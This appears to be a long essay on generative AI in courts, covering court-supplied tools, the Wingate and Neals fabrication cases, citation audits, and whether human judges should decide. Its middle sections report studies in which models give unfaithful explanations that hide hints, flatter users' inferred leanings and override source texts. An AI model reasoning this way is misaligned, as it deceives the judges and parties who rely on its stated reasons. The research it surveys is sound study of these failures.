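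A detector can also miss the most important errors, because it analyzes wording, while most judges who use AI use it for research. If a clerk copies a false quotation from a chatbot's answer and writes the surrounding paragraphs by hand, the opinion will look human-written. The detector would also flag a machine-drafted opinion whose citations were all correct. Checking the citations is a better use of time for anyone worried about accuracy.

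### Courts that supply the tools

In the United States, how AI is used in chambers depends largely on each judge. In Brazil and China, court systems build or buy AI tools and add them to the software judges use. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026), in *JudgeGPT*, compare the three countries' tools by purpose, separating the core work of judging from court management and dealings with the public. They stress that the results depend on governance, the courts' data and local conditions.

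Brazil's courts have a backlog of around 80 million cases. The Supreme Federal Court started in 2018 with VICTOR, a program that sorts incoming appeals by whether they raise a legal issue the court has already identified as generally important. In December 2024 the court introduced MARIA, which uses generative AI to draft summaries of decisions and reports on what has happened in a case. These drafts cover the parts of a judgment that describe the case, not the part that decides it, but a description can still influence the decision if it leaves out an argument.

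Chinese courts have gone further in connecting such tools to every stage of a case. In 2024, the intermediate court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a language model that assists judges from the filing of a case to the draft of the judgment. Some Chinese courts also use older software that compares a judge's proposed decision with decisions in similar cases and issues a warning if it departs too far from them. This reverses the usual "human in the loop" arrangement, in which a person reviews the machine's output. A warning could catch a careless sentence, but it could also make a judge hesitate to make an unusual decision that the facts justify, particularly if her superiors see the warning too.

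An official tool has advantages over a clerk's private chatbot account. The court knows that people are using it, can keep the logs, can test it before release, and can fix an error for everyone at once. But an error nobody notices also reaches every courtroom that uses the tool.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

The best-documented failure in an American court began when a clerk used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. Teachers, professors, students, parents and several organizations sued to stop it. On July 20, federal judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

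The order got basic facts about the case wrong. As Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, recounts from the appeals court's opinion, it named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never been parties. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University among them. The order also:

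- listed two officials as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles;
- claimed, without evidence, that the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel programs;
- attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory," that appear nowhere in its text;
- relied on sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version, backdated to July 20, without explaining the change. When the state asked him to restore the original to the record, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical." The corrected version still cited a nonexistent decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation the same month.

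In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate to ask what part AI had played. Wingate replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant," and that somebody had mistakenly docketed an early draft before his chambers' usual review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and described a new procedure for checking drafts.

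By then Wingate had replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case proceeds, and the state had appealed. At the hearing, one of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That is hard to answer, because deleting a false case from an order does not show whether the judge would have reached the same decision without it.

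On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion cited "extraordinarily grave errors" and, as quoted in Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*, described the orders as "sloppy edicts." Smith wrote that the panel was "lucky" to have the original order, which had survived only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. One colleague joined the whole opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only its last paragraph, so all three agreed on the new judge but only two joined the criticism. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

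AI was only one reason for the result. The majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, a mistake judges also make without AI. What happened in his chambers is known only from his own account, so it is impossible to say which errors came from Perplexity and which from people.

Wingate's explanation accounts for the first order reasonably well. If somebody docketed a rough draft by accident, the review never took place, and a rule that no order leaves chambers without review might have prevented the error. His explanation does much less to account for the second order. By the time he issued it, the state had told him that the first was unreliable, and the obvious response was to check every name, quotation and citation. Either nobody did, or someone did and missed a case that a search by name would have exposed. Backdating the new version and hiding the old one then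 weakened the appeal, which was the remaining safeguard, because an appeals court can't examine an order it doesn't have.

This hurt the plaintiffs, although they had not written the order and nobody has ruled that their case is weak. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the plaintiffs start over before another judge, 15 months after they first won.

### An intern in New Jersey and a judge in Cartagena

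Three days after Wingate's first order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer had pointed out that it misstated the outcomes of several cases and quoted passages that were not in the decisions it cited. In his own letter to the Administrative Office that October, Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the opinion was issued before his chambers had finished reviewing it.

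Neals's chambers banned such use, but he had announced the ban only by word of mouth, and it didn't stop the intern. A proper citation check, in which someone opens each source and compares it with the draft, should have caught the errors. A quick search to confirm that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong, because they were real.

The Colombian case is different because the judge disclosed his use of ChatGPT. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had to decide whether an autistic boy's health insurer must cover his therapies without charging the family fees. He ruled for the boy, and included in his ruling several questions he had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from such fees, and ChatGPT answered yes.

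Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling in judgment T-323 of 2024 and found no violation of due process, because Padilla had reached and justified the decision himself. It accepted that judges may use chatbots for support, but not as a substitute for their own reasoning, and called for guidelines.

Padilla's openness let the Constitutional Court examine what he had done. Nobody could do the same with the Mississippi draft until the parties, a newspaper and a senator had asked questions. But Padilla's ruling did not verify the chatbot's answers. A chatbot's "yes" about Colombian law has no authority unless somebody finds the provision behind it, and a judge who had found the provision would not have needed the "yes." The distinction that saved the ruling is also hard to apply, because written reasons can show that a judge had adequate grounds of his own but not how much more confident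 he became once a machine had agreed with him.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Nobody knows the error rate of rulings in which judges used AI, because nobody knows how many such rulings there are or how many of them are bad. We therefore can't conclude from a handful of scandals that judges' use of AI is dangerous, or from their small number that it is safe.

The number of publicly known fabrications in court orders is not enough to estimate how common they are without knowing what share come to light. Suppose a country's courts issue 100,000 AI-assisted orders, and the public hears about five that contain fabrications. If half of all such orders come to light, there are 10, a rate of 0.01 percent. If only one in 200 comes to light, there are 1,000, a rate of 1 percent, which is a serious problem.

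Errors in some kinds of order will probably go unnoticed. In both American cases, the errors came out because a lawyer with a reason to object read the ruling closely. A debtor who never responds to a lawsuit won't look up the law cited in the default judgment against him. The errors people found were also obvious. Mississippi's lawyers knew who was suing their client, so 11 extra plaintiffs stood out. If the order had instead left out the state's best argument, they might have attributed the omission to the judge's opinion of the case.

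Courts often don't count the cases involving false precedents generated by AI. South Korea's court administration has drawn up countermeasures, but 최 (2026) reports in *AI가 만들어낸 가짜판례 버젓이… 법원은 알고도 무관심* that it keeps no separate tally of these cases or of referrals for discipline. Without a tally, it will be hard to tell whether the countermeasures work.

A small random audit would answer much of this. The Los Angeles audit of default judgments uncovered defects that no collection of complaints could have revealed. A court could draw 300 of its orders at random and have someone open every citation and compare every quoted fact with the record. If none contained a fabrication, the true rate would very likely be below 1 percent, since a court with a 1 percent rate would pass this test only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The audit should include orders written without AI, because human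 clerks misquote cases too and nobody has published how often. The auditors should not know which orders were written with AI.

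## Whether a model's reasons can be inspected

An auditor can check whether every source cited in a court order exists and whether the order quotes it correctly, but these checks don't reveal why a model read a disputed word one way rather than the other. The reasons a chatbot gives on request often read well, but it takes separate evidence to show that they influenced its answer.

### Four kinds of opacity

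People who call a language model a black box may mean any of four problems, which have different remedies.

One obstacle to inspecting a model's reasons is secrecy about its training data and system prompt. Publishing them would end the secrecy, although nobody could read trillions of words of training text.

A company may also replace the model behind a product name without notice, so a lawyer who repeats a judge's March question in November may be testing a different model. Even researchers can't always tell whether a model has changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a very different result for DeepSeek-R1 from an earlier team's, and lists a silent update among the possible causes. A court can avoid this problem by using its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

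Even an expert with access to a model's weights can't read its reasons from them, because the file contains only billions of numbers. Researchers can recover fragments of the computation. For example, *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) estimated which verdict a model was leaning toward at the end of each sentence of its reasoning, by converting its internal state into probabilities for the possible answers. This method can show when the verdict settled, but not why.

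Finally, anyone can read the explanation a model writes for its answer, but that explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. A court could have the training data, a frozen version of the model and all its weights, and still not know whether the explanation is faithful.

### Hints slipped into questions

Nobody can read a model's true reasons and compare them directly with the ones it states, so experimenters test the stated reasons by introducing a known influence on the answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

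*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly picks Mississippian, but switches to B, Hohokam, when the experimenters add "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B." In one version of its reasoning, the model openly defers to the professor. In another, it doesn't mention the professor and states that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. The second version is the worrying one because it uses a false claim to justify an answer that came from the professor's supposed opinion.

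Responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned the professor's influence in 59 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer, compared with 7 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart. The rates for two other reasoning models were 47 and 68 percent. Rates were lower for most other hints, and close to zero for every model when the user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" A judge who argues with a chatbot challenges it in much the same way, and Suttle and Lillis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often changed its verdict when a judge did so.

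Training on ratings may be part of the cause. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses, and it strongly preferred the ones that hid the hint.

Another 2025 experiment, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, used six kinds of hint and found lower rates. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. In 2026, Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed a model's answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint was a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent when it was an expert's opinion, and 35.5 percent when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

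Reasoning models write a long working trace before the answer that the user sees. Using a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5 percent of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A court that files only the final answer would lose the part of the record that discloses more.

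These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Young's two ways of scoring the same cases gave 69.7 and 82.6 percent overall, and 53.9 and 97.3 percent for the expert's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39, 59 and 75 percent in three experiments with different hints and scoring. A model can also leave out the hint without concealing its reasons. Chua and Evans found that answers changed 1 to 5 percent of the time without any hint, while their hints typically switched 10 to 30 percent. In the worst combination, 5 percent against 10, up to half of the switches could have nothing to do with the hint, and honest reasoning wouldn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint could prompt a model to look again at an option it had dismissed and find a sound argument for it, and that argument would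 then be the real reason for its answer.

Exam questions with blunt hints are also very unlike office work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to it in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted signs of the user's own leanings in emails, notes and profiles. Answers followed those leanings in 43 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the set-up. Every model recorded its decision to tailor the answer less often when the material came through a search tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw documents. An instruction to state how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between the search tool and the user's message for seven models and widened it for four.

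An AI assistant that searches the files in a judge's chambers could pick up from her old memos that she tends to side with insurers, then present that leaning to her as a neutral reading of an insurance policy.

### The same test on a legal question

Suppose a court asks a model 100 times whether "vehicle" covers the bicycle of the cyclist in the park, and gets "no" 80 times. The court then adds a line to the file noting that the city attorney thinks the rule covers bicycles, asks another 100 times, and gets "no" only 30 times. None of the 70 "yes" answers mentions the attorney. They quote a broad dictionary definition and discuss the danger to pedestrians. The court can see that the attorney's opinion shifted about 50 answers in 100 only by comparing the two sets.

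Nobody seems to have published exactly this test on legal questions, but several experiments are similar. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies it to moral verdicts by adding a line about an expert who disagrees to 100 online anecdotes whose narrators were, according to readers, clearly in the wrong. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests models that grade other texts. Labels giving a text's date or its source, such as "expert," changed the grades, but the written rationales almost never mentioned the labels. *DLawBench* (2026) found that models in legal consultations adopt the client's version of events and then build legal support for it, which the paper calls "professionally packaged error."

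Sadhu and colleagues ran the closest legal experiment. They kept the facts of a case and changed the law that the model had to apply. For example, they asked whether a state had violated the right to private life, then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. They told the models to name the authority they relied on, and the models named the right one in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. The verdict depended on it much less consistently:

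| Material | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Treaty article | 31–59% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Area of law | 30–77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43–50% |
| Excerpts from US decisions | Name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% |

An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The fairest comparison therefore uses only cases where the right answer changes. The confidentiality agreements included 12 such cases, and the models changed their verdict in 50 to 67 percent of them. The remaining failures may reflect poor legal skill rather than unfaithful reasoning, because the models answered only 58 to 77 percent of the contract questions correctly. In the last row, the excerpt may have contained enough for a model to identify the holding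 without the case name, as a lawyer might.

Some of the changes come from ordinary prompt sensitivity. In the human rights cases, rewording the question without changing the law altered 14 to 23 percent of verdicts. The experiment used about 30 cases per model and tested no leading commercial model, so the exact rates may not carry over. But it is a good reason not to treat the fact that a model's opinion cites the right precedent as evidence that the precedent determined the result.

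### What developers can change

A planted hint stands in for any influence that the user can't see, and the developer is the party best placed to exert one. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that a model's answers reflect its creators' choices and not the average of human language. A judge who asks a chatbot what a word means therefore gives a private company, with its own interests, some influence over the law. They offer these examples:

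- xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company's head of engineering said that an employee had "pushed the change without asking" and that xAI had reversed it.
- DeepSeek's model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square.
- OpenAI's o3-mini declined to suggest existing laws as inspiration for one aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. When the researchers named Anthropic instead, it offered the European Union's Digital Markets Act.
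- ChatGPT uses "delve" more than most Americans do. Curl and colleagues attribute this to the Nigerian and Kenyan workers who produced much of the data for its later training.

The first three examples show that developers can steer answers and sometimes do, but none involves the meaning of a word in a lawsuit. People also noticed them because a refusal is easy to spot, while a slight lean toward insurers' readings of "accident" would not be easy to spot. The "delve" example requires no bad intent, but it concerns which words a model uses, not how it interprets them.

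*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training can affect how a model handles a text. It gave models source documents that conflicted with what their training favored. In 65 percent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. A judge needs a model to read the contract she gives it, so a trained habit of overriding the text is a problem even if the developer meant well.

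Curl and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that law clerks influence judges too. They answer that judges vet and employ their clerks, while a company can alter its chatbot at any time. The second is that dictionaries also reflect their publishers' choices. They answer that a dictionary defines a word out of context, whereas a chatbot can take a position on the case itself, so a judge is likely to defer more to the chatbot. They do not object to using models to gather historical sources, which a judge can then read.

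Their argument is strongest against a commercial chatbot. A court that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would write the system prompt itself, and the developer could not later change that copy. The court would still inherit every choice the developer had made in training.

### Contesting an interpretation

A party who loses a dispute over the meaning of a word normally challenges the reasons for that reading. She can cross-examine an expert witness and check the dictionary entry the judge used. Bernstein, in *Democratizing Interpretation*, values the duty to give reasons because it leaves an interpretation more open to challenge than outsourcing the question does.

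That works less well if the model's stated reasons didn't produce its answer. The cyclist might refute the dictionary argument, and the model might still answer "yes" on other grounds because the attorney's note is still in the file. She can't argue against the note's influence if she doesn't know about it.

Repeating the judge's query may not help either. If the judge reported 30 "yes" answers out of 30 and the cyclist's lawyer gets 12 out of 30 some months later, the appeals court can't tell whether the difference came from the judge's wording, other material in her conversation with the model, or a change the company made to the model. Record-keeping duties matter because good records would rule out some of these explanations.

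A model can give a true reason for a denial that is still of little use to the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing but has assets above the limit and already owns a home, either of which disqualifies it. A model's explanation mentions only the assets, so the family reduces them, reapplies and is turned down because of the home. The paper tested 20 models on seven systems of rules, using denials with several causes. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true cause, 37 percent left out something the applicant would also have had to change to succeed. The leading commercial models gave enough information in 92 to 99 percent of the denials with several causes.

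He had turned the rules into a program, so he could check this exactly. A disputed statute has no complete list of grounds, so an appellant may refute the ground in the model's explanation and then lose on one missing from it.

### Judges' hidden motives and the value of a rerun

The best reply is that judges would fail the same test. In the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, sympathy influenced the human judges, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* describes a stronger view, held by some scholars, that judges' legal arguments are "mere rhetoric" concealing political decisions. Honesty alone would not fix the problem. According to Bar-Ilan University's page on Ori Katz's research, sympathy affects judges' interpretations unconsciously, although an instruction to follow the plain meaning significantly reduces the effect.

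In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) took 180 disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text, and asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people how they read the wording. Typically, about three quarters of them agreed on a reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in four out of five cases. He concludes that judges are mostly sincere, if imperfect. The result fits sincerity better than pretext, but a judge may reach the popular reading for a bad reason, so it can't rule out hidden motives in any one case.

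Anyone with access to a model can run it again with one fact changed, which is one clear advantage over a judge, who cannot forget a case and decide it afresh with a different defendant. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) runs this kind of test on Korean court decisions, changing only details such as gender, nationality or regional origin. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed one concept in a question at a time and compared the actual effect on the answer with the effect that the model's explanation implied. In some cases the explanations hid the influence of social bias.

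A lawyer can also use reruns to test a stated reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. If the model wrote that a bicycle is a vehicle because it has wheels and carries a person, the lawyer can ask it whether a skateboard and a sled are vehicles. If the answers don't fit the stated reason, she can show them to the appeals court.

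One rerun proves very little, however. If a model answers "yes" 70 percent of the time whatever the cyclist's nationality, two single runs will disagree in 42 percent of comparisons (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To measure a difference to within 5 percentage points, when answers are close to evenly split, the lawyer needs *n* runs of each version:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.05, so n ≈ 770

Software can rerun a model many times with little effort, but someone has to choose which fact to change, and people test for the influences they already suspect. The opposing party can also run its own variations. Purushothama and colleagues showed that the format of a question can be enough to reverse an answer, so each party may present a set of reruns that favors its side.

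Rerunning the model also can't reveal a developer's influence, because the training and hidden instructions stay the same in every run. Only the developer could remove them and compare the results. Trying other companies' models would help somewhat, but this would miss any bias they all share.

The other difficulty is that a party may lack what is needed to repeat the judge's query properly: her exact prompt, the earlier messages, any attached documents, the settings and the same version of the model. The judge may have everything except that version of the model, while a party appealing her decision may have none of it. Most of the experiments on hints used open-weight models, which anyone can keep and rerun. Being able to repeat a query is a real advantage over a human judge, but with a commercial chatbot, mainly the company can do this.

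### Judging the reasons on their merits

How a model reached its conclusion may not matter if the reasons it gives are good. Nobody rejects a valid proof because of how its author thought of it, and Volokh would judge a program's opinions the same way. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given Claude entire case files and accepts its opinions largely because they read persuasively. They object that a model can produce a well-reasoned opinion without working from the sources to a conclusion, and that people have trusted such opinions because they used to be evidence that somebody had done that work.

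Readers can still check much of an opinion without knowing who or what wrote it. If it argues that a statutory definition settles the case, they can read the definition and follow the argument. They can't do this when the model's answer is itself the evidence. For example, a well-written answer doesn't show that ordinary speakers would call a sunken trampoline "landscaping", because that depends on how those speakers use the word.

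Checking the model's reasons on their merits also can't settle a case in which the law allows either result. The reasons for both outcomes can pass inspection, as with the contradictory answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's work, and then whatever tipped the model toward one outcome decides who wins. This is another reason to ask the model for arguments on both sides, as Waldon and colleagues recommend. If both arguments hold up, the judge should give no weight to which one the model chose.

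## Should a human judge decide?

When both sides of a case have sound legal arguments, somebody still has to choose between them. Many lawyers think a person should make that choice, however good the models become. They have several reasons, though some would no longer apply if the models improved.

### Who answers for the choice

Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that interpreting a law always involves choices about values, even for judges who say they only look up what the words mean. One of their examples is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about a 1964 law against sex discrimination in employment. Justice Gorsuch held that the law protects gay and transgender employees, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not fire a woman for the same thing. Justice Alito objected that hardly any American in 1964 would have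 read the law that way. Both justices are textualists, but they disagreed about whether the attitudes of 1964 were part of the context of the words. Evidence about usage, whether from a model or a survey, cannot settle that disagreement.

A further argument, from accountability, is that whoever makes such a choice for the public needs the authority to make it and must answer for it. A federal judge holds a constitutional office and signs her decisions, which a higher court can reverse. Pruss and Allen therefore think she would breach her duty by handing over the decision, even to a perfect opinion poll. They point out that a coin toss would also remove her personal biases, but it wouldn't be judging. In their view, she may ask a model what "vehicle" usually means and treat the answer as flawed evidence, but must never ask it whether a parent with a stroller broke the park rule.

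Newsom drew much the same distinction, but it is smaller than it looks. If a model defines "physically restrained" as requiring physical force, the judge has little left to decide about a robber who only pointed a gun.

A judge might instead choose the values herself, by telling the model which method of interpretation to use, and leave the rest to the model. Coan and Surden tried this in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, giving GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two recent Supreme Court cases, about abortion and race in university admissions. Some prompts told the models to be originalists, who hold that the Constitution means what the public understood it to mean when it was adopted. The longer originalist prompt added that a meaning counts as settled only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognized it, and that precedent and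 moral reasoning may fill the gaps.

| Method in the prompt | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule the precedent allowing race as a factor in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal, "living" Constitution | Yes | No |
| Originalist, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalist, long description | Yes | Yes |

The two models gave matching answers to each of the eight prompts. (The last entry comes from Coan and Surden's table of results, but their discussion describes the models as keeping the precedent there too.) On abortion, two descriptions of the same method produced opposite results. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment," meaning that value judgments a court removes from one stage of a decision reappear at another, in this case in the wording of the prompt.

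This was a small illustration with old models, but the point doesn't depend on the models' skill, because the wording of the instructions would matter at least as much with a model that follows them more exactly. The person who writes the instructions could therefore still be making the important choice, and the losing side needs to know who that person was. If a court's technology office writes the standard prompt, the judge who signs the decision may not know that anyone made that choice.

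A judge's signature doesn't guarantee accountability either. Albright (2023) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges made lenient bail decisions 50 percent more often in marginal cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime, because they can point to the algorithm.

### A hearing before a person

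International human rights law gives everyone a right to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, considers that this requires access to a human judge (Satterthwaite (2025), *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, report to the General Assembly). The treaty behind the right dates from 1966 and doesn't mention machines, so her reading needs a reason why it matters that the judge is human.

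Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, suggests some reasons to have a human judge decide. She can feel empathy and imagine herself in a party's place, and her everyday life in the same society gives some assurance that she will be reasonable. If the cyclist rode into the park to reach an injured child, the judge knows what that kind of fear is like.

Another reason is that a party can change a judge's mind. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases the right to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. Models respond to arguments too, but often too readily, and a judge who agrees with whoever spoke last doesn't give the parties a real hearing. When Coan and Surden gave the two models standard counterarguments, both reversed themselves in all eight cases. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it listed only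 points against the model's first answer and ended by telling it to rewrite its decision.

Developers may be able to fix this defect in the models' behavior. Suttle and Lillis already found that the large commercial models were harder to sway than some others. A future model could be suitable if a hearing only requires a decision-maker who yields to good arguments and resists bad ones. But no model can do the job if the decision-maker must be someone who could one day be in the party's position. People disagree about which of these a hearing requires, and a test of accuracy can't settle that disagreement.

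Coan and Surden note that the federal appeals courts send a large share of their cases through summary procedures, in which the judges who nominally decide the cases give them very little attention. If a model took over these cases, the litigants would not lose an attentive judge. Anyone who defends human judges because they listen should also object to these procedures.

### Exceptions and changes in the law

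Legislators can't foresee every case, so rules sometimes produce results nobody wanted. A judge can recognize an exception, and a high court can abandon a precedent that has turned out badly. GPT-5's perfect record of following rules suggests that recent models are poorly suited to this. In Coan and Surden's test, the models kept both precedents when the prompt named no method, although the Supreme Court later rejected both. Coan and Surden think that a program that predicts text from past text naturally tends to preserve existing law. But their prompt also told the models to apply the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, which made that answer much more likely.

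Using a model to draft opinions raises the same concern in a milder form. Re points out that in common-law countries a court's reasons are part of the law, because later courts use the opinion to work out what a precedent requires. A model that writes the reasons therefore also writes part of the rule that courts will apply in later cases.

A formalist would answer that exceptions let judges apply their own preferences without saying so, and that the legislature can repair a bad rule. But the legislature acts later and for everyone, which doesn't help the cyclist who has already paid her fine. Amending the US Constitution is so hard that a bad rule in it may never be repaired.

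The argument is much weaker for ordinary trial courts. They must follow higher courts' precedents, and most of their cases are routine, so nearly all reasonable judges would reach the same result. Coan and Surden expect the temptation to let models decide some of these cases to become irresistible, at first behind "a fig leaf of independent human judgment." But the case with the injured child looks at first like any other bicycle fine, and somebody has to notice that it is different.

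### A few companies and the same mistake everywhere

Under the UN's principles on judicial independence, judges should decide without improper influence "from any quarter or for any reason." Satterthwaite warns that a handful of companies in a few countries control the most advanced models, which gives them some power to define what counts as knowledge about law.

Courts already rely on companies for legal databases, which is a fair answer to the general worry about relying on them for AI. But even if a court ran its own copy of an open-weight model, somebody would have to choose the model and write its instructions. If the justice ministry did this, it would give the government influence over the courts, where it is a party to many cases. Satterthwaite notes that judges could also face reprisals for departing from an official system's recommendations. She thinks the judiciary should decide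 which tools to adopt, but few courts seem ready. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44 percent of people working in the courts had used AI for their work, but only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines.

Sharing one model also changes how mistakes are spread across courts. Suppose 12 appeals courts each interpret a new statute, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the courts disagree is:

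1 − 0.9¹² − 0.1¹² ≈ 0.72

Disagreement is useful because it shows lawyers and the Supreme Court that there is a question to settle. If all 12 courts adopt the answer of one model that also has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, an average of 1.2 courts still get the statute wrong, but the courts are now either all right or all wrong. When they are all wrong, there is no conflicting decision to alert anyone.

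Human judges' errors aren't independent either, since judges attend similar law schools and read the same treatises. Also, once someone noticed a shared model's mistake, one correction could fix it everywhere. Using models from different companies would help less than expected, because rival models can make the same errors. The two models in Coan and Surden's test came from competing companies and agreed on everything.

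### The skill to review

In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeals judge, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and had put its paragraph in his judgment. He called it "jolly useful." He explained that he could safely use the paragraph because he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing himself. Future judges may not already know the answer if models have done most of their drafting.

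In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) argues that lawyers build expertise by drafting, researching and learning how confident to be when the law is uncertain, and that AI disrupts all three. The conclusion about judges follows if reviewing a draft takes the same expertise as writing one.

Judges who leave drafting to clerks still manage to review the drafts, which seems to count against this. But most of them spent years drafting as lawyers, and many were clerks themselves. If today's clerks mainly edit a model's drafts, the effect on judging may not appear until they become judges, perhaps 25 years from now, so nobody can have measured it yet. Drafting may also turn out to be like searching printed indexes of cases, a skill that lawyers gave up without much harm. I expect drafting to matter more, because people often discover a gap in an argument only when they try to write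 it down.

### Delay, cost and inconsistent judges

The treaty that guarantees an impartial tribunal also guarantees a hearing without unreasonable delay. In a 2019 survey that Satterthwaite cites, 49 percent of people had faced a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of them had sought advice. Someone who can't afford to bring a case, or who waits years for a decision, gets little benefit from the right to a human judge.

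This is a strong argument for using models somewhere in the process, but it is less clear that they have to decide cases. Suppose a case takes a court 20 hours, with 18 spent on reading, research and writing, and two on weighing the arguments. A model that did the first 18 hours of work would save 90 percent of the time and leave the decision with the judge. Letting the model decide as well would save only two more hours. But the judge would also have to check the model's work. If checking it properly took her ten hours on top of the two for weighing the arguments, the saving would fall to 40 percent, and a court with a backlog would be tempted to make two hours cover both.

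Human judges are also inconsistent, so two people with the same case can get different results. Supporters of AI often cite a 2011 study in which judges seemed to become harsher just before lunch. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* re-examines the study and concludes that it can't support an argument about AI. The case for AI can rest instead on experiments in which judges disagreed about identical files. The legal scholar Christoph Winter compares human and artificial judges on equal treatment, transparency and independence, which is fairer than measuring a machine against an ideal judge. A stable model has a real advantage on equal treatment. But it would still be unjust if it treated everyone equally badly, and much of the inconsistency would return if each judge worded the prompt differently.

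### How a model differs from a law clerk

Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* responds to a retired appeals judge who tried an AI tool and was alarmed after finding that it wrote competently. The article argues that every objection to AI drafting applies equally to clerks and staff attorneys, whose drafts American judges have signed for over a century without anyone calling it an abdication.

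Clerks do draft the great majority of American judicial opinions. Re calls the results "ratified rationalizations," meaning reasons that someone else wrote and the judge endorsed. He compares chambers to a painter's studio, where apprentices do much of the work and the master signs it. But some people have objected, criticizing appeals courts for how little their judges contribute to summary decisions.

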